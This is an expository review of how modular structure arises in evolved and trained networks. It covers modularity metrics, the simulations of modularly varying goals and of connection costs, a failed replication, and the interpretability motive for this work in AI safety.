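# Modularly varying goals and connection costs as causes of modularity in evolved and trained networks

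## What network modularity is and how it is measured

Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into modules, which are groups of units that are densely connected to one another, or that jointly do one job, and that are only weakly connected to the rest. Biologists use the term for networks of genes, proteins or nerve cells, and machine-learning researchers for the artificial neurons of a trained model. Eyes, hearts and livers are obvious biological examples. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, such organs recur from species to species, often with surprisingly little change. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) collects further examples at every scale, from proteins built of nearly independent pieces to food webs with compartments.

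When small networks evolve in simulation with a fixed goal and no other selection pressure, they usually do not become modular, even if the task splits cleanly into parts. A standard example is the retina task, in which a network receives eight pixels and has to decide whether target patterns appear on the left half, the right half or both. An engineer would build a detector for each half and a small part that combines their answers, but evolved networks generally mix the processing of the two halves.

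There are two hypotheses about what the simulations lack. The hypothesis of modularly varying goals is that modules form when the goal keeps changing while its subgoals stay the same. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) works this out mathematically. The connection-cost hypothesis is that modules form as a by-product of selection for fewer or shorter connections. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tests this in simulations.

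### Networks, and two ways of producing them

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and a set of edges that each join two nodes. A neural network can be treated as a graph, with its units as the nodes and its connections as the edges. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The graph can keep the sizes of these weights or record only which connections exist.

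A genetic algorithm searches for good networks by imitating natural selection. It starts from a population of random candidates and scores each one with a fitness function supplied by the programmer, for instance the share of retina patterns the candidate classifies correctly. The algorithm copies the better candidates into the next generation, sometimes splices pairs of them together, and makes small random changes by adding a connection, deleting one, or altering a weight. It then scores the new generation and repeats the process for thousands of rounds. Selection depends only on the score, not on how a candidate arrives at its answers.

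Modern AI models come from gradient descent instead. Here there is a single network and a loss function $L$, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and every training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

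where $\eta$ is a small step size. A mutation touches a connection or two, while a gradient step adjusts all the weights together and hardly ever leaves one at exactly zero. An ordinary fully connected layer therefore ends training with all its connections in place, and any modules have to appear as a pattern of strong and weak weights.

### Why tangled networks are the default

Part of the explanation is that far more wirings are non-modular than modular. Suppose a network has ten units for the left half of a task and ten for the right. There are 100 possible links between the two groups, so there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) ways of having each link present or absent. Only one of them keeps the groups fully separate, and only about one in $10^{22}$ has five or fewer links between them. Most wirings of either kind fail the task, but a network can often compensate for stray links elsewhere,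 so there is no reason to expect the working ones to be mostly modular. Lorenz and colleagues state more generally that modular solutions are a tiny fraction of the solution space and that the best solution is often not modular.

Selection also favours links between the two halves of the network. Suppose a half-evolved left detector misfires on certain patterns, and a mutation adds a link from a unit on the right that happens to suppress some of those errors. The score rises, so the algorithm copies the mutant. Mutations often add links between the halves, because 100 of the 190 possible pairs in the twenty-unit network lie across the divide. Later improvements come to depend on the link, and eventually deleting it would lower the score. A crossing link that does nothing also survives, because it doesn't lower the score. Lorenz and colleagues describe a model in which a signalling pathway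 had to respond to two different signals. Modules did appear under constant selection, but they were hard to maintain because the population drifted to tangled networks of equal fitness.

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic illustration of the advantage of modules in 1962. Two watchmakers build watches of about a thousand parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus has to start over each time he puts down an unfinished watch. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work at each call, and he prospers. Likewise, one part of a modular organism can improve without ruining the others. But this advantage accrues over many generations, while selection acts on current fitness. A changing goal could make ease of adaptation an advantage within a few generations. A connection cost works more directly, by reducing fitness for every unnecessary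 connection.

### Q and normalised Q

To test either idea, one needs a number for how modular a network is. The usual one comes from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Their algorithms split networks into communities, and would split a completely random network as readily as any other, so they needed a way to tell good divisions from meaningless ones. The share of edges that fall inside groups will not do by itself, because putting every node into one big group makes that share 1. Newman and Girvan therefore subtracted the share that would fall inside groups by chance:

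$$Q = \sum_i \left( e_{ii} - a_i^2 \right)$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of all edges with both ends in group $i$, and $a_i$ is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to nodes in group $i$. If edge ends paired up at random, an edge would have both ends in group $i$ with probability $a_i \times a_i$, which is why $a_i$ is squared.

Take two triangles, ABC and DEF, with one extra edge between C and D. The graph has seven edges and so fourteen edge ends. Each triangle contains three whole edges, so $e_{ii} = 3/7$, and seven of the fourteen ends, so $a_i = 1/2$. Each triangle contributes $3/7 - 1/4 = 5/28$, and

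$$Q = 2 \times \frac{5}{28} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

Other divisions of this graph have a lower Q. Putting all six nodes in one group gives $1 - 1 = 0$. Swapping C and D between the two groups leaves only two edges inside groups, which gives $2/7 - 1/2 \approx -0.21$. A network's Q is the highest value found for any division, here 0.36.

Newman and Girvan report that Q typically falls between about 0.3 and 0.7 for networks with strong community structure. One of their tests used friendships in a university karate club that later broke up over fees. The best division into two groups had a Q of around 0.4, and their recommended method put all but one member on the side they actually took.

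Q is a poor scale for comparing networks, though. If six triangles are joined in a ring by single edges, each triangle has two edges leaving it instead of one, so it is less isolated than before, yet Q rises to $18/24 - 1/6 \approx 0.58$. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) gives the general rule that, of two graphs with the same type of modular structure, the larger has the higher Q. A network without modules can also score above zero. A plain ring of six nodes has no distinct parts, but cutting it into two arcs of three gives $4/6 - 1/2 \approx 0.17$, because the search for the best division returns one whether or not the network has real modules.

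Normalised Q, or Qm, corrects for this by fixing both ends of the scale:

$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{rand}}{Q_{max} - Q_{rand}}$$

$Q_{rand}$ is the average Q of comparable random networks, and $Q_{max}$ is the highest Q possible for a comparable network. The two joined triangles have a modest Q but a Qm of 1, because no rewiring that keeps the number of edges at each node the same would give a higher Q.

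Even Qm values are hard to compare across papers. Some teams use random networks that preserve only the number of edges, while others also preserve the number at each node. Teams also differ in whether they take connection weights into account, and they usually estimate $Q_{max}$ and the best division with searches that can miss the true optimum. A Qm of 0.4 in one paper and 0.3 in another may therefore reflect different methods of calculation. Comparisons are more reliable between a treatment and a control within a single experiment, scored in the same way.

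### Structure and function

Q is computed from a network's connections, so it measures structural modularity. Functional modularity concerns what the parts do, for example which subtask fails when a part is removed. People often assume that a network with one kind of modularity also has the other.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network to compare structural modularity with specialisation. It had two modules of 25 neurons, each of which received the image of one handwritten digit. Each module had to recognise its own digit and learn one bit about the other, which was whether the two digits were both odd or both even. Béna and Goodman set the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that were present, which determines the structural modularity score, $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$. With two equal modules,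 this score cannot exceed 0.5. They measured specialisation in three ways: by trying to read each digit from each module's activity, by silencing one module, and by correlating a module's activity across inputs that shared a digit.

When Q was above 0.4, and fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between modules remained, the modules were still only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This result shows that structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity, but it comes from a toy network on an artificial task, so we cannot infer from it how often the two differ in larger systems. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Signals travel along paths of many steps, and a structural division becomes a functional one only if those longer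 paths are divided in the same way.

A network can also have functional modules without having structural ones. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, studied the gap genes, which help lay out the body segments of a fly embryo. In their model, each of three stretches of the embryo needs only three of the four main genes. For instance, removing the gene *knirps* has little effect between 35 and 47% of the way from front to back. The resulting subcircuits behave differently, producing fixed expression boundaries toward the front and moving ones further back. But they share most of their genes, and the network is too small and densely connected to contain separate clusters.

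### Verdicts that change with the measure

In neural networks, weights are also a poor proxy for the information that units pass to one another, so any Q computed from weights is unreliable. A strong connection into a unit that never activates carries no information, two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a weak connection may carry the one bit that determines the answer.

Findings on modularity in trained networks are mixed. A group that included Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, clustered networks by their weights. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Other researchers report, however, that Filan told them a rerun with a different measure had found no modularity beyond chance. That account is second-hand, and the group's follow-up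 points the other way. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) found that clusters drawn from weights alone picked out important and coherent groups of neurons. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Berkeley clustering method and measured the share of squared weight that fell inside clusters. Its image classifier scored 0.6 with two clusters, where a random division gives 0.5, and the researchers called the clusters highly enmeshed.

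Researchers can also apply the Q formula to similarities between units instead of connections, but the modules they find depend on how they define similarity. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculated one Q from correlations of activity and another from the weights. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared "upstream" measures, which count two units as similar if they respond alike to inputs, with "downstream" measures, which count them as similar if they affect the output alike. Measures within each family mostly agreed on which units belonged together, but the two families agreed little with each other, even with the same networks and formula.

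Measured modularity also depends on what counts as a unit. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part harms only task A and removing another harms only task B. In one type of network, removing sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. Removing directions in the network's joint activity, each a combination of many neurons, gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not. A Q computed from the wiring may not detect modules of this kind. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* rejects Q because it does not carry over well from simple layered networks to architectures that are hard to draw as a graph.

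### The route into AI safety

These biological hypotheses reached AI safety through John Wentworth's post "Evolution of Modularity", which summarised a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology. Wentworth concluded from it that systems optimised for a goal tend to develop modules that mirror their environment, so trained neural networks probably have internals that people can understand. If an AI system were modular, researchers could inspect it part by part, and if its goals occupied a separate part, they might be able to find and change them. Wentworth later mentored a team that investigated when modules form, starting with an attempt to reproduce the neural-network simulation behind the idea of modularly varying goals.

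## Evolutionary simulations in which the goal keeps changing

Most of the evidence for modularly varying goals comes from computer simulations by Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science. Kashtan and Alon began the series in 2005 with *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, in which they evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. For each, they compared runs under a fixed goal with runs in which the goal kept switching between two versions built from the same subgoals.

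### The logic circuits

A logic gate receives signals that are either true or false and produces one such signal. The circuits contained only NAND gates, which output false when both inputs are true and true in every other case. With enough NAND gates one can build any logical function. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and one output, and its genome was a string of bits that specified the wiring. The fixed goal was

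$$(X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ AND } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A perfect circuit therefore outputs true only when X differs from Y and Z also differs from W. In the other treatment the goal changed every 20 generations, alternating between this function and the same function with OR in place of AND:

$$(X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ OR } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

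Both goals need the same two XORs, and only the final step differs.

Circuits that evolved under the fixed goal had a Qm of 0.12, only slightly higher than that of random networks. Under the alternating goal, Qm was 0.54, and the circuits had a separate module for each XOR and a third part that combined their outputs.

A modular circuit needs few wiring changes to switch between the AND and OR goals. An XOR takes four NAND gates, so two XOR modules, with outputs A and B, use eight. Three more gates, P, S and R, can combine these outputs, with R giving the circuit's answer. For the AND goal, P receives A and B, and R receives P on both inputs, which inverts it. S is idle. For the OR goal, P receives A twice, S receives B twice, and R receives P and S. If S is already wired to B while idle, switching goals changes only one connection into P and one into R. The modular solutions that Kashtan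 and Alon found for the two goals also differed by two connections.

In a tangled circuit the same gates may contribute to both XORs and to the final step, so replacing AND with OR will usually take many more changes. When the goal switches every 20 generations, a lineage that needs two mutations to catch up has a large advantage over one that needs ten. Kashtan and Alon explain that repeated switching guides the population to a region where the fitness peaks for the different goals (networks that no small change can improve) lie close together. This region seems to consist of modular networks. They observed this in their own runs, and the failed replication described below concerns whether it holds in general.

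### The retina task

The neural networks had four layers and received the eight pixels of the retina task, arranged four wide and two high. Under the fixed goal, they had to detect whether target patterns appeared on both the left and the right. The changing goal alternated between this task and detecting whether a target appeared on at least one side. Qm was 0.15 with the fixed goal and 0.35 with the changing one. The networks from the changing runs had one part for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two. They also contained some small wiring patterns, known as network motifs, more often than random networks do.

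The gap is smaller for the retina networks than for the circuits, 0.20 instead of 0.42. Alon's group regards a Qm above 0.3 as typical of modular networks, so the retina networks only just qualify. The retina result is more relevant to AI because its networks are at least distantly related to modern ones, but it is also weaker.

Other researchers accept the fixed-goal half of the finding. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists five studies of modularity that used the retina task, and describes non-modular networks as the usual outcome even though evolution could benefit from splitting the problem. Researchers disagree about whether switching the goal changes this outcome.

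### The controls and the size penalties

Kashtan and Alon tested whether any change of goal would produce modules, by keeping the population from settling, when they switched between goals that did not share subgoals. Lorenz and colleagues report that no modules appeared and that evolution sped up less than it did with related goals. Shared subgoals therefore seem to be necessary for modules to evolve, at least in these systems.

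A second control began with networks that were already modular and evolved them under a fixed goal. Their modularity quickly fell. A fixed-goal run could produce a non-modular network either because the search never finds the rare modular solutions or because selection moves away from them, and this control points to the second explanation. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, which applies the idea to living bacteria, describes the loss as the rapid evolution of connections that reduce modularity but raise fitness. The goal therefore has to keep changing for the modules to last.

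The simulations also reduced the fitness of circuits and networks above a certain size, which complicates the interpretation. In a later version of the circuit experiment, Alon's group subtracted 0.05 for each gate beyond ten, on a scale where a perfect set of answers earns 1. Because every NAND gate has exactly two inputs, a limit on gates also limits connections, and a cost on connections is the rival explanation for modularity. The simulations may therefore have tested changing goals and connection costs together.

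The penalty alone can't explain the modularity, because the fixed-goal runs also had the penalty and stayed non-modular. In the later experiment, the penalty even favored non-modular circuits, since the best of them were one gate smaller than the modular ones. Switching goals also seems to produce modularity without a penalty. When Clune and colleagues ran the retina task with changing goals and selected networks on performance alone, the networks still became modular. Those networks had a fixed maximum number of units, though, and a size limit might help changing goals produce modularity, for example by making it harder to keep a separate non-modular solution for each goal and switch between them.

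### Faster evolution and quicker adaptation

In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) compared fixed goals with several kinds of changing goal. They defined speed as the number of generations an initially random population needs to achieve a given goal. Changing the goal sped up evolution, sometimes greatly, but only in certain cases, and modularly varying goals produced the largest speed-ups. According to Lorenz and colleagues, randomly varying goals sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. In *Switching Goals*, a Weizmann Institute account for general readers, Kashtan gives repeatedly exchanging an OR for an AND as an example of a change that produced a large speed-up.

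The speed-up was larger for harder problems. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* suggests that changing goals push populations off local fitness maxima, where every small change makes a network worse although much better networks exist elsewhere. A population under a fixed goal can stay at such a point for thousands of generations. When the goal changes, the same network is no longer at a maximum and selection can move it again. The solvable model of Kashtan and colleagues explains the same effect mathematically. However, a population could escape a local maximum in this way and still evolve a non-modular network.

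Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, looked more closely at what happens to circuits when the goal switches. This time the subgoals changed while the final step stayed the same. An XOR could become an EQ, which is true when its two inputs are equal, or the reverse. The goal changed every 20 generations in runs of 100,000 generations, and a wide range of other switching times gave similar results.

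After a few thousand generations, populations adapted to each switch quickly, often within one generation. They usually needed only one or two mutations, although the new goal required a different output for about half of all input combinations. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to the same change and needed about five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues traced the quick adaptation to a few positions in the genome, which they call genetic triggers. In one evolved circuit, two positions carried most of the information about which goal was current. A mutation at a trigger changed a whole module from computing XOR to computing EQ.

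The same pattern appeared in simulated RNA molecules. RNA is a chain that folds into loops and stems, and the goal was a cloverleaf shape with three hairpin loops. In the runs with a changing goal, one hairpin at a time in the target shape became an open loop and later changed back. Again, a single mutation could often open or close an entire hairpin. This extends the result only a little beyond circuits, because a folded RNA molecule is unlike a neural network and its hairpins are modules almost by construction.

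In the study's most important test, circuits evolved under changing goals also adapted rapidly to goals they had never met, but only if those goals had the same overall form as the earlier ones: a function of X and Y, a function of Z and W, and a final step that combines the two. These new goals either recombined familiar subgoals or included one new subgoal. When the new goal was random and lacked this form, the same circuits adapted as slowly as circuits evolved under a fixed goal, or even more slowly.

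### Goals that differ from place to place

In nature, conditions differ between places as well as over time. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009), in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated four localities with 1,000 NAND circuits in each. In every generation, a tenth of each population migrated to neighbouring localities. Each goal was an AND of two functions, each either XOR or EQ. In some runs all four localities had the same goal, and in others each had a different one. In half of the runs, one randomly chosen population died out every 100 generations, and migrants from neighbouring localities recolonised the empty locality.

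Only one of the four combinations produced modular circuits, and it did so with or without recombination (splicing two parents' genomes) in the genetic algorithm.

| Goals in the four localities | Extinctions | Qm with recombination | Qm without recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | No | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Same | Yes | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Different | No | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Different | Yes | 0.40 | 0.42 |

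The ancestry of the surviving circuits explains the pattern. Without extinctions, each locality evolved its own specialists, and migrants could not compete with them. A surviving lineage changed locality less than once in 10,000 generations, so it effectively faced a fixed goal. With extinctions, a surviving lineage moved about every 260 generations, and 87% of its moves were to a locality that had just become empty, compared with the 22% expected by chance. The migrants' descendants therefore faced a changing goal, even though the goal within each locality stayed the same.

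This makes the study a good test of the original idea. The runs with different goals and no extinctions had as much variety in goals as the runs that produced modules, but no single lineage had to adapt to that variety, and no modules formed. Modules also failed to form in the runs with extinctions and a shared goal, which had the same disruption but no variety in goals.

Kashtan and colleagues also showed that modularity evolved even when it lowered fitness. For one of the goals, two EQs joined by an AND, non-modular circuits needed 11 gates and modular ones needed 12. The extra gate reduced fitness by 0.05, but the modular circuits still prevailed because their descendants could fill an empty locality within a few generations. With recombination, two migrants could each contribute a suitable module, and a fully adapted circuit typically appeared after one generation, compared with two or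 three with mutation alone.

Modularity was highest with an extinction about every 20 generations. It declined slowly as extinctions became rarer, but remained high over three orders of magnitude in extinction rate. Randomly timed extinctions gave a Qm of 0.33. When more than about 70% of each population migrated in every generation, the circuits usually failed to reach any goal, and modularity was very low. Occasional bursts of migration without extinctions raised Qm only to 0.22.

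Clune and colleagues found that a changing goal had a strong effect in their retina runs when it switched quickly, but a weak one when it switched slowly. This is probably because a population with a long time between switches can adapt fully to the current goal and lose whatever modularity it had, as in the control that started from modular networks. They question how much of the modularity in nature this mechanism can explain, because nobody knows how many environments change in a modular way or whether they change often enough.

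### The failed replication

All the circuit results so far come from Alon's group. In 2022 a team that John Wentworth mentored at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to reproduce the retina result from scratch. They used a genetic algorithm, the same eight-pixel retina and the same two goals, "left and right" and "left or right". Their networks were not modular under either the changing goal or the fixed one. They varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents, and still found no modules.

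The main difference the team reported from the original experiment was a simpler procedure for selecting which networks reproduce. Kashtan and Alon had used separate populations, or islands, and every ten generations they copied the 50 best networks from each island to all the others. Islands tend to preserve variety, which could help a search find rare solutions, although no one has shown that it made the difference here. The team thought such details shouldn't matter if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as the 2005 paper suggests. That is a fair point about generality, but it doesn't settle whether an exact repeat of the original experiment would work. The 2005 paper's online supplement had disappeared by May 2022, though Kashtan still had the code and was willing to share it.

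The team did not rerun the logic-circuit experiment, where the reported effect was much larger, and later asked other researchers to try. Several follow-ups support that half of the 2005 paper, but there seems to be no published independent rerun of the experiment.

The team explains the result by suggesting that repeated switching between the same two goals may select for networks tuned to that one switch. A modular network can cope with many different changes, but a non-modular network may handle one particular change just as well or better. Hundreds of identical switches might therefore give such a network an advantage that it doesn't have in a run with a fixed goal.

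Suppose, for example, that a retina network has one unit that is active when both sides contain a target, and another that is active when at least one side does. Each unit depends on all eight pixels, so the network has no left and right modules. When the goal changes from "and" to "or", the network only has to change which of the two units drives the output. A modular network would need just as small a change, so fast switching between these goals would not favour the modular design. Modularity would help with a new goal, such as "a target on the left but not on the right". A network with separate left and right detectors could adapt by altering a few connections near the output, but the non-modular network could not, because neither of its two units indicates which side a target is on.

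On this account, Kashtan and Alon were right that switching leads to places where the solutions for both goals lie close together, but wrong to expect those places to be modular. The genetic triggers that Parter and colleagues found fit the first half of the account fairly well, because they are a form of tuning to past switches. But the circuits with those triggers were modular, and they adapted quickly to unfamiliar combinations of subgoals, which a network tuned to a single switch should not do. Tuning and modularity therefore seem to occur together in logic circuits. Some of those runs switched at random among three goals instead of alternating between two, which would make narrow tuning harder.

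The retina runs of Clune and colleagues are stronger evidence against the explanation. This separate team used a different selection algorithm, and changing goals still produced modular networks without a connection cost. At the fastest switching rates, these networks were about as modular as those the team evolved with a connection cost. If switching between "and" and "or" generally favoured tuned, non-modular networks, these networks should have been non-modular too. Mutations worked in essentially the same way as in the 2005 paper: a network could gain or lose a whole connection, and each weight could take only four values. Such details affect how easily evolution can separate two halves of a network, and they may matter more than the choice of parents.

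The AI Safety Camp team also acknowledged that their search might have been unable to find the modular solutions under any goal, which they couldn't distinguish from tuning at the time. A useful test would be to start their simulation from a hand-built modular network and switch the goal as before. If the modules survived, the problem was that the search couldn't find them, whereas if they decayed, selection wasn't preserving them. The team instead proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subgoals, so that no network would go through the same switch twice.

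Clune, Beckmann and colleagues (2010) reported an earlier case in which an evolutionary search failed to find modules even though they would have helped. They studied HyperNEAT, an algorithm that evolves a compact rule for generating a network's connections instead of evolving each connection separately. HyperNEAT easily produces regular patterns, but it failed to produce modular networks on problems where modules should be useful. Performance improved when the researchers imposed modularity by hand, but two techniques meant to encourage modules to evolve increased neither modularity nor performance. Selection for modular networks has little effect if mutations rarely produce them.

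One attempt to replicate the retina effect failed, and another, by an independent group, succeeded. Most likely, a changing goal can produce modules in small neural networks but doesn't do so reliably, and the outcome depends on parts of the setup that nobody has yet isolated.

### Modules in a constant environment

Another objection is that the simulations, even if correct, may not apply to much of biology. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) point out that many modular systems serve needs that hardly change. Their example is the gene network that sets the front and back of each segment in a developing fly. This network forms a robust module and has a similar function in a wide range of species. If only changing goals could preserve the module, the demands on a fly's segments would have had to keep fluctuating all this time, which seems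 unlikely.

Their alternative is specialisation. Every cell in a body has the same genome, but different tissues need different sets of active genes. Evolution often adds a new tissue while keeping the old ones, so one network has to produce both the old pattern of gene activity and a new one. In this account the goals accumulate instead of replacing one another, and the network can go from one pattern to the other without a mutation.

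Espinosa-Soto and Wagner tested this with simulated networks of ten genes. Each gene $i$ is either active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$), and at each time step its state depends on the others:

$$s_i(t+1) = \sigma\left(\sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\right)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if gene $j$ activates gene $i$, $-1$ if gene $j$ represses gene $i$, and 0 if there is no link. The function $\sigma$ gives 1 for a positive sum and $-1$ otherwise. A pattern is stable if the network stays in it once it reaches it. To score a network, the researchers started it 500 times from noisy copies of the desired pattern and measured how close it ended up to that pattern. In each noisy copy, every gene had a 15% chance of being in the wrong state.

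They evolved 200 populations for 500 generations to produce pattern I, and then for another 1,500 generations to produce both pattern I and a new pattern II. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity rose in most populations. In one example, the best network's Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39 and its normalised score from $-0.1$ to 0.7. A normalised score of 1 corresponds to the most modular of 1,000 random networks, not the most modular network possible, so these scores aren't comparable with the Qm values from Alon's group. One module tended to contain the five constant genes and the other the five that changed.

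To see why, suppose that gene 0 has to be active in both patterns, and that gene 5 has to be active in one and inactive in the other. If gene 5 activates gene 0, the link helps in the first pattern but does harm in the second, where gene 0's other inputs have to outweigh it. A link from gene 0 to gene 5 also causes a conflict, because gene 0 is constant and pushes gene 5 toward the same state in both patterns. Links within each group cause no such conflict. Selection therefore removes links between the groups, and the noisy starting states make their removal more important.

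Several controls support this. Modularity did not rise when selection continued for pattern I alone, or when there was no selection. With both patterns under selection, it stayed at its new level for at least 10,000 more generations, even though the environment was constant. It also rose in networks of 20 genes, with higher and lower mutation rates, and with pairs of randomly chosen patterns.

Modularity did not rise when all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. The equation above suggests why. Reversing every state also reverses every sum, so apart from ties, a network that is stable in pattern I is also stable in its mirror image, and the second pattern creates no conflict for modules to relieve. For two tasks to favor modularity, some parts must stay the same while others change.

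Adding a third pattern split the genes into smaller groups that changed together, further increasing both modularity and the number of modules. In another experiment, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner introduced a fourth pattern that combined the state of one existing module from pattern II with the state of the other from pattern III. Populations acquired it much faster than they acquired random patterns. Here, too, modules made it easier to adapt to new combinations of familiar parts, although no changing goal had selected for that ability.

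This mechanism is also another possible explanation for why bacterial species from variable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. The modules may have evolved through repeated adaptation by mutation, as Alon's group proposes. But a single bacterium also responds to its surroundings by switching genes on and off, and a genome that has to support several such responses faces the same conflict as in the model.

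It is debatable how different the two mechanisms are. The AI Safety Camp team considered them nearly the same, because both favour networks that can do well on two goals using mostly the same parts. But with changing goals, mutations have to rewire the network after each change, while a specialised network already contains both behaviours and the starting conditions determine which one appears. Selection for ease of rewiring acts only when the goal changes, whereas a conflict between two patterns lowers fitness in every generation. That would explain why modules can persist in a constant environment in the specialisation model but decay in the changing-goals model.

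The usual reply to the objection is that changing goals are one cause of modularity among several. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner themselves call changing goals the best current candidate explanation in environments that do fluctuate. Lorenz and colleagues discuss other causes, including gene duplication and selection for networks that remain stable when disturbed. Gene duplication can create modules without any selection for them. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and endorses the view that modules need both mutations that tend to create them and selection that can reinforce them. The need for suitable mutations fits the simulations well. The circuits, the gene networks and Clune and colleagues' retina runs all used mutations that could add or remove single links, whereas HyperNEAT, which generates all the links from one rule, produced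 no modules.

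## Evolutionary simulations in which connections are costly

Under the connection-cost hypothesis, selection should favour networks with fewer or shorter connections, because connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Modules would then form as a by-product, even without a changing goal and whether or not they help a population adapt. Clune and colleagues trace the idea to the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, but nobody had tested it in simulated evolution before their 2013 study. In the closest earlier work, a preference for short connections made networks more modular as they learned, but a later study with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the effect.

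### The retina task with a fixed goal

Clune and colleagues evolved networks to detect whether target patterns appeared on both the left and the right of the retina. The goal never changed. One treatment selected for performance alone, and the other for both performance and low connection cost. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation. The networks had three hidden layers of at most eight, four and two units, and connections ran only from one layer to the next.

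The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections:

$$C = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, d_{ij}^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a connection runs from unit $i$ to unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two units. The eight pixels sat in a row, and their positions and the output's were fixed. Before each calculation of $C$, the program moved the hidden units to the positions that made it smallest. Because the distances are squared, one connection of length 4 adds as much to $C$ as sixteen of length 1.

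The algorithm compared networks in pairs rather than subtracting this cost from the fitness score. In about three comparisons out of four, only performance counted. In the rest, a network won if it was no worse on either performance or cost and better on at least one. If neither network won, the algorithm picked the one whose scores were less common in the population. This method kept performance the more important objective without requiring the researchers to decide how much performance a saved connection was worth.

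The two treatments ended far apart. All the figures below except the percentages are medians.

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks that separate left pixels from right pixels | 0% | 56% |
| Networks with a perfect detector for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Share of patterns classified correctly | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
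| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

To check for a left-right split, the program divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and recorded whether the left and right pixels fell into different groups. A network had a perfect detector for each half if one unit always gave the correct answer for the left side and another always gave it for the right. The Q values are not normalised, so they are not comparable with the Qm of 0.35 that Kashtan and Alon reported for the same task with a changing goal.

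Adding a connection cost also improved performance. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because networks with fewer units and connections have fewer values to tune, and because a mutation disrupts less of a modular network.

To test adaptation, the researchers collected 50 networks with perfect scores from each treatment, then switched the goal. Finding 50 perfect networks for the "and" goal took 110 runs with a connection cost and 320 without one. They restarted evolution 50 times from each network, keeping the connection cost for networks that had evolved with it. Those networks adapted about twenty times faster, although they had not been selected for this ability through earlier changes of goal.

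### Why cheap networks that work are modular

Clune and colleagues also mapped how performance depends on cost and modularity (Q). There are about $10^{90}$ possible networks for the retina task, far too many to check, and a random sample of more than two billion contained none that performed well. They therefore wrote a search that favoured networks that performed well and networks whose cost and Q were far from those of any already found. The map shows the best network found at each combination of cost and Q, though the search may have missed better ones.

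Perfect networks occurred throughout the map, and many had high costs and were not modular. This helps to explain why selection for performance alone does not produce modules. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. Populations selected for performance alone mostly stayed in the high-cost, non-modular region, and many ended in parts of it where the search had found no perfect network. The connection cost moved populations out of this region.

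Mixing the two halves raises the connection cost because it requires longer connections. Suppose the pixels are one unit apart, and count only the connections from them. A hidden unit connected to the four left pixels has the lowest cost when placed in the middle of them, where the squared lengths of its connections sum to $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 5$. Two such units, one for each half, have a total cost of 10. A single unit connected to all eight pixels has a cost of 42, with the same number of connections as the two units combined.

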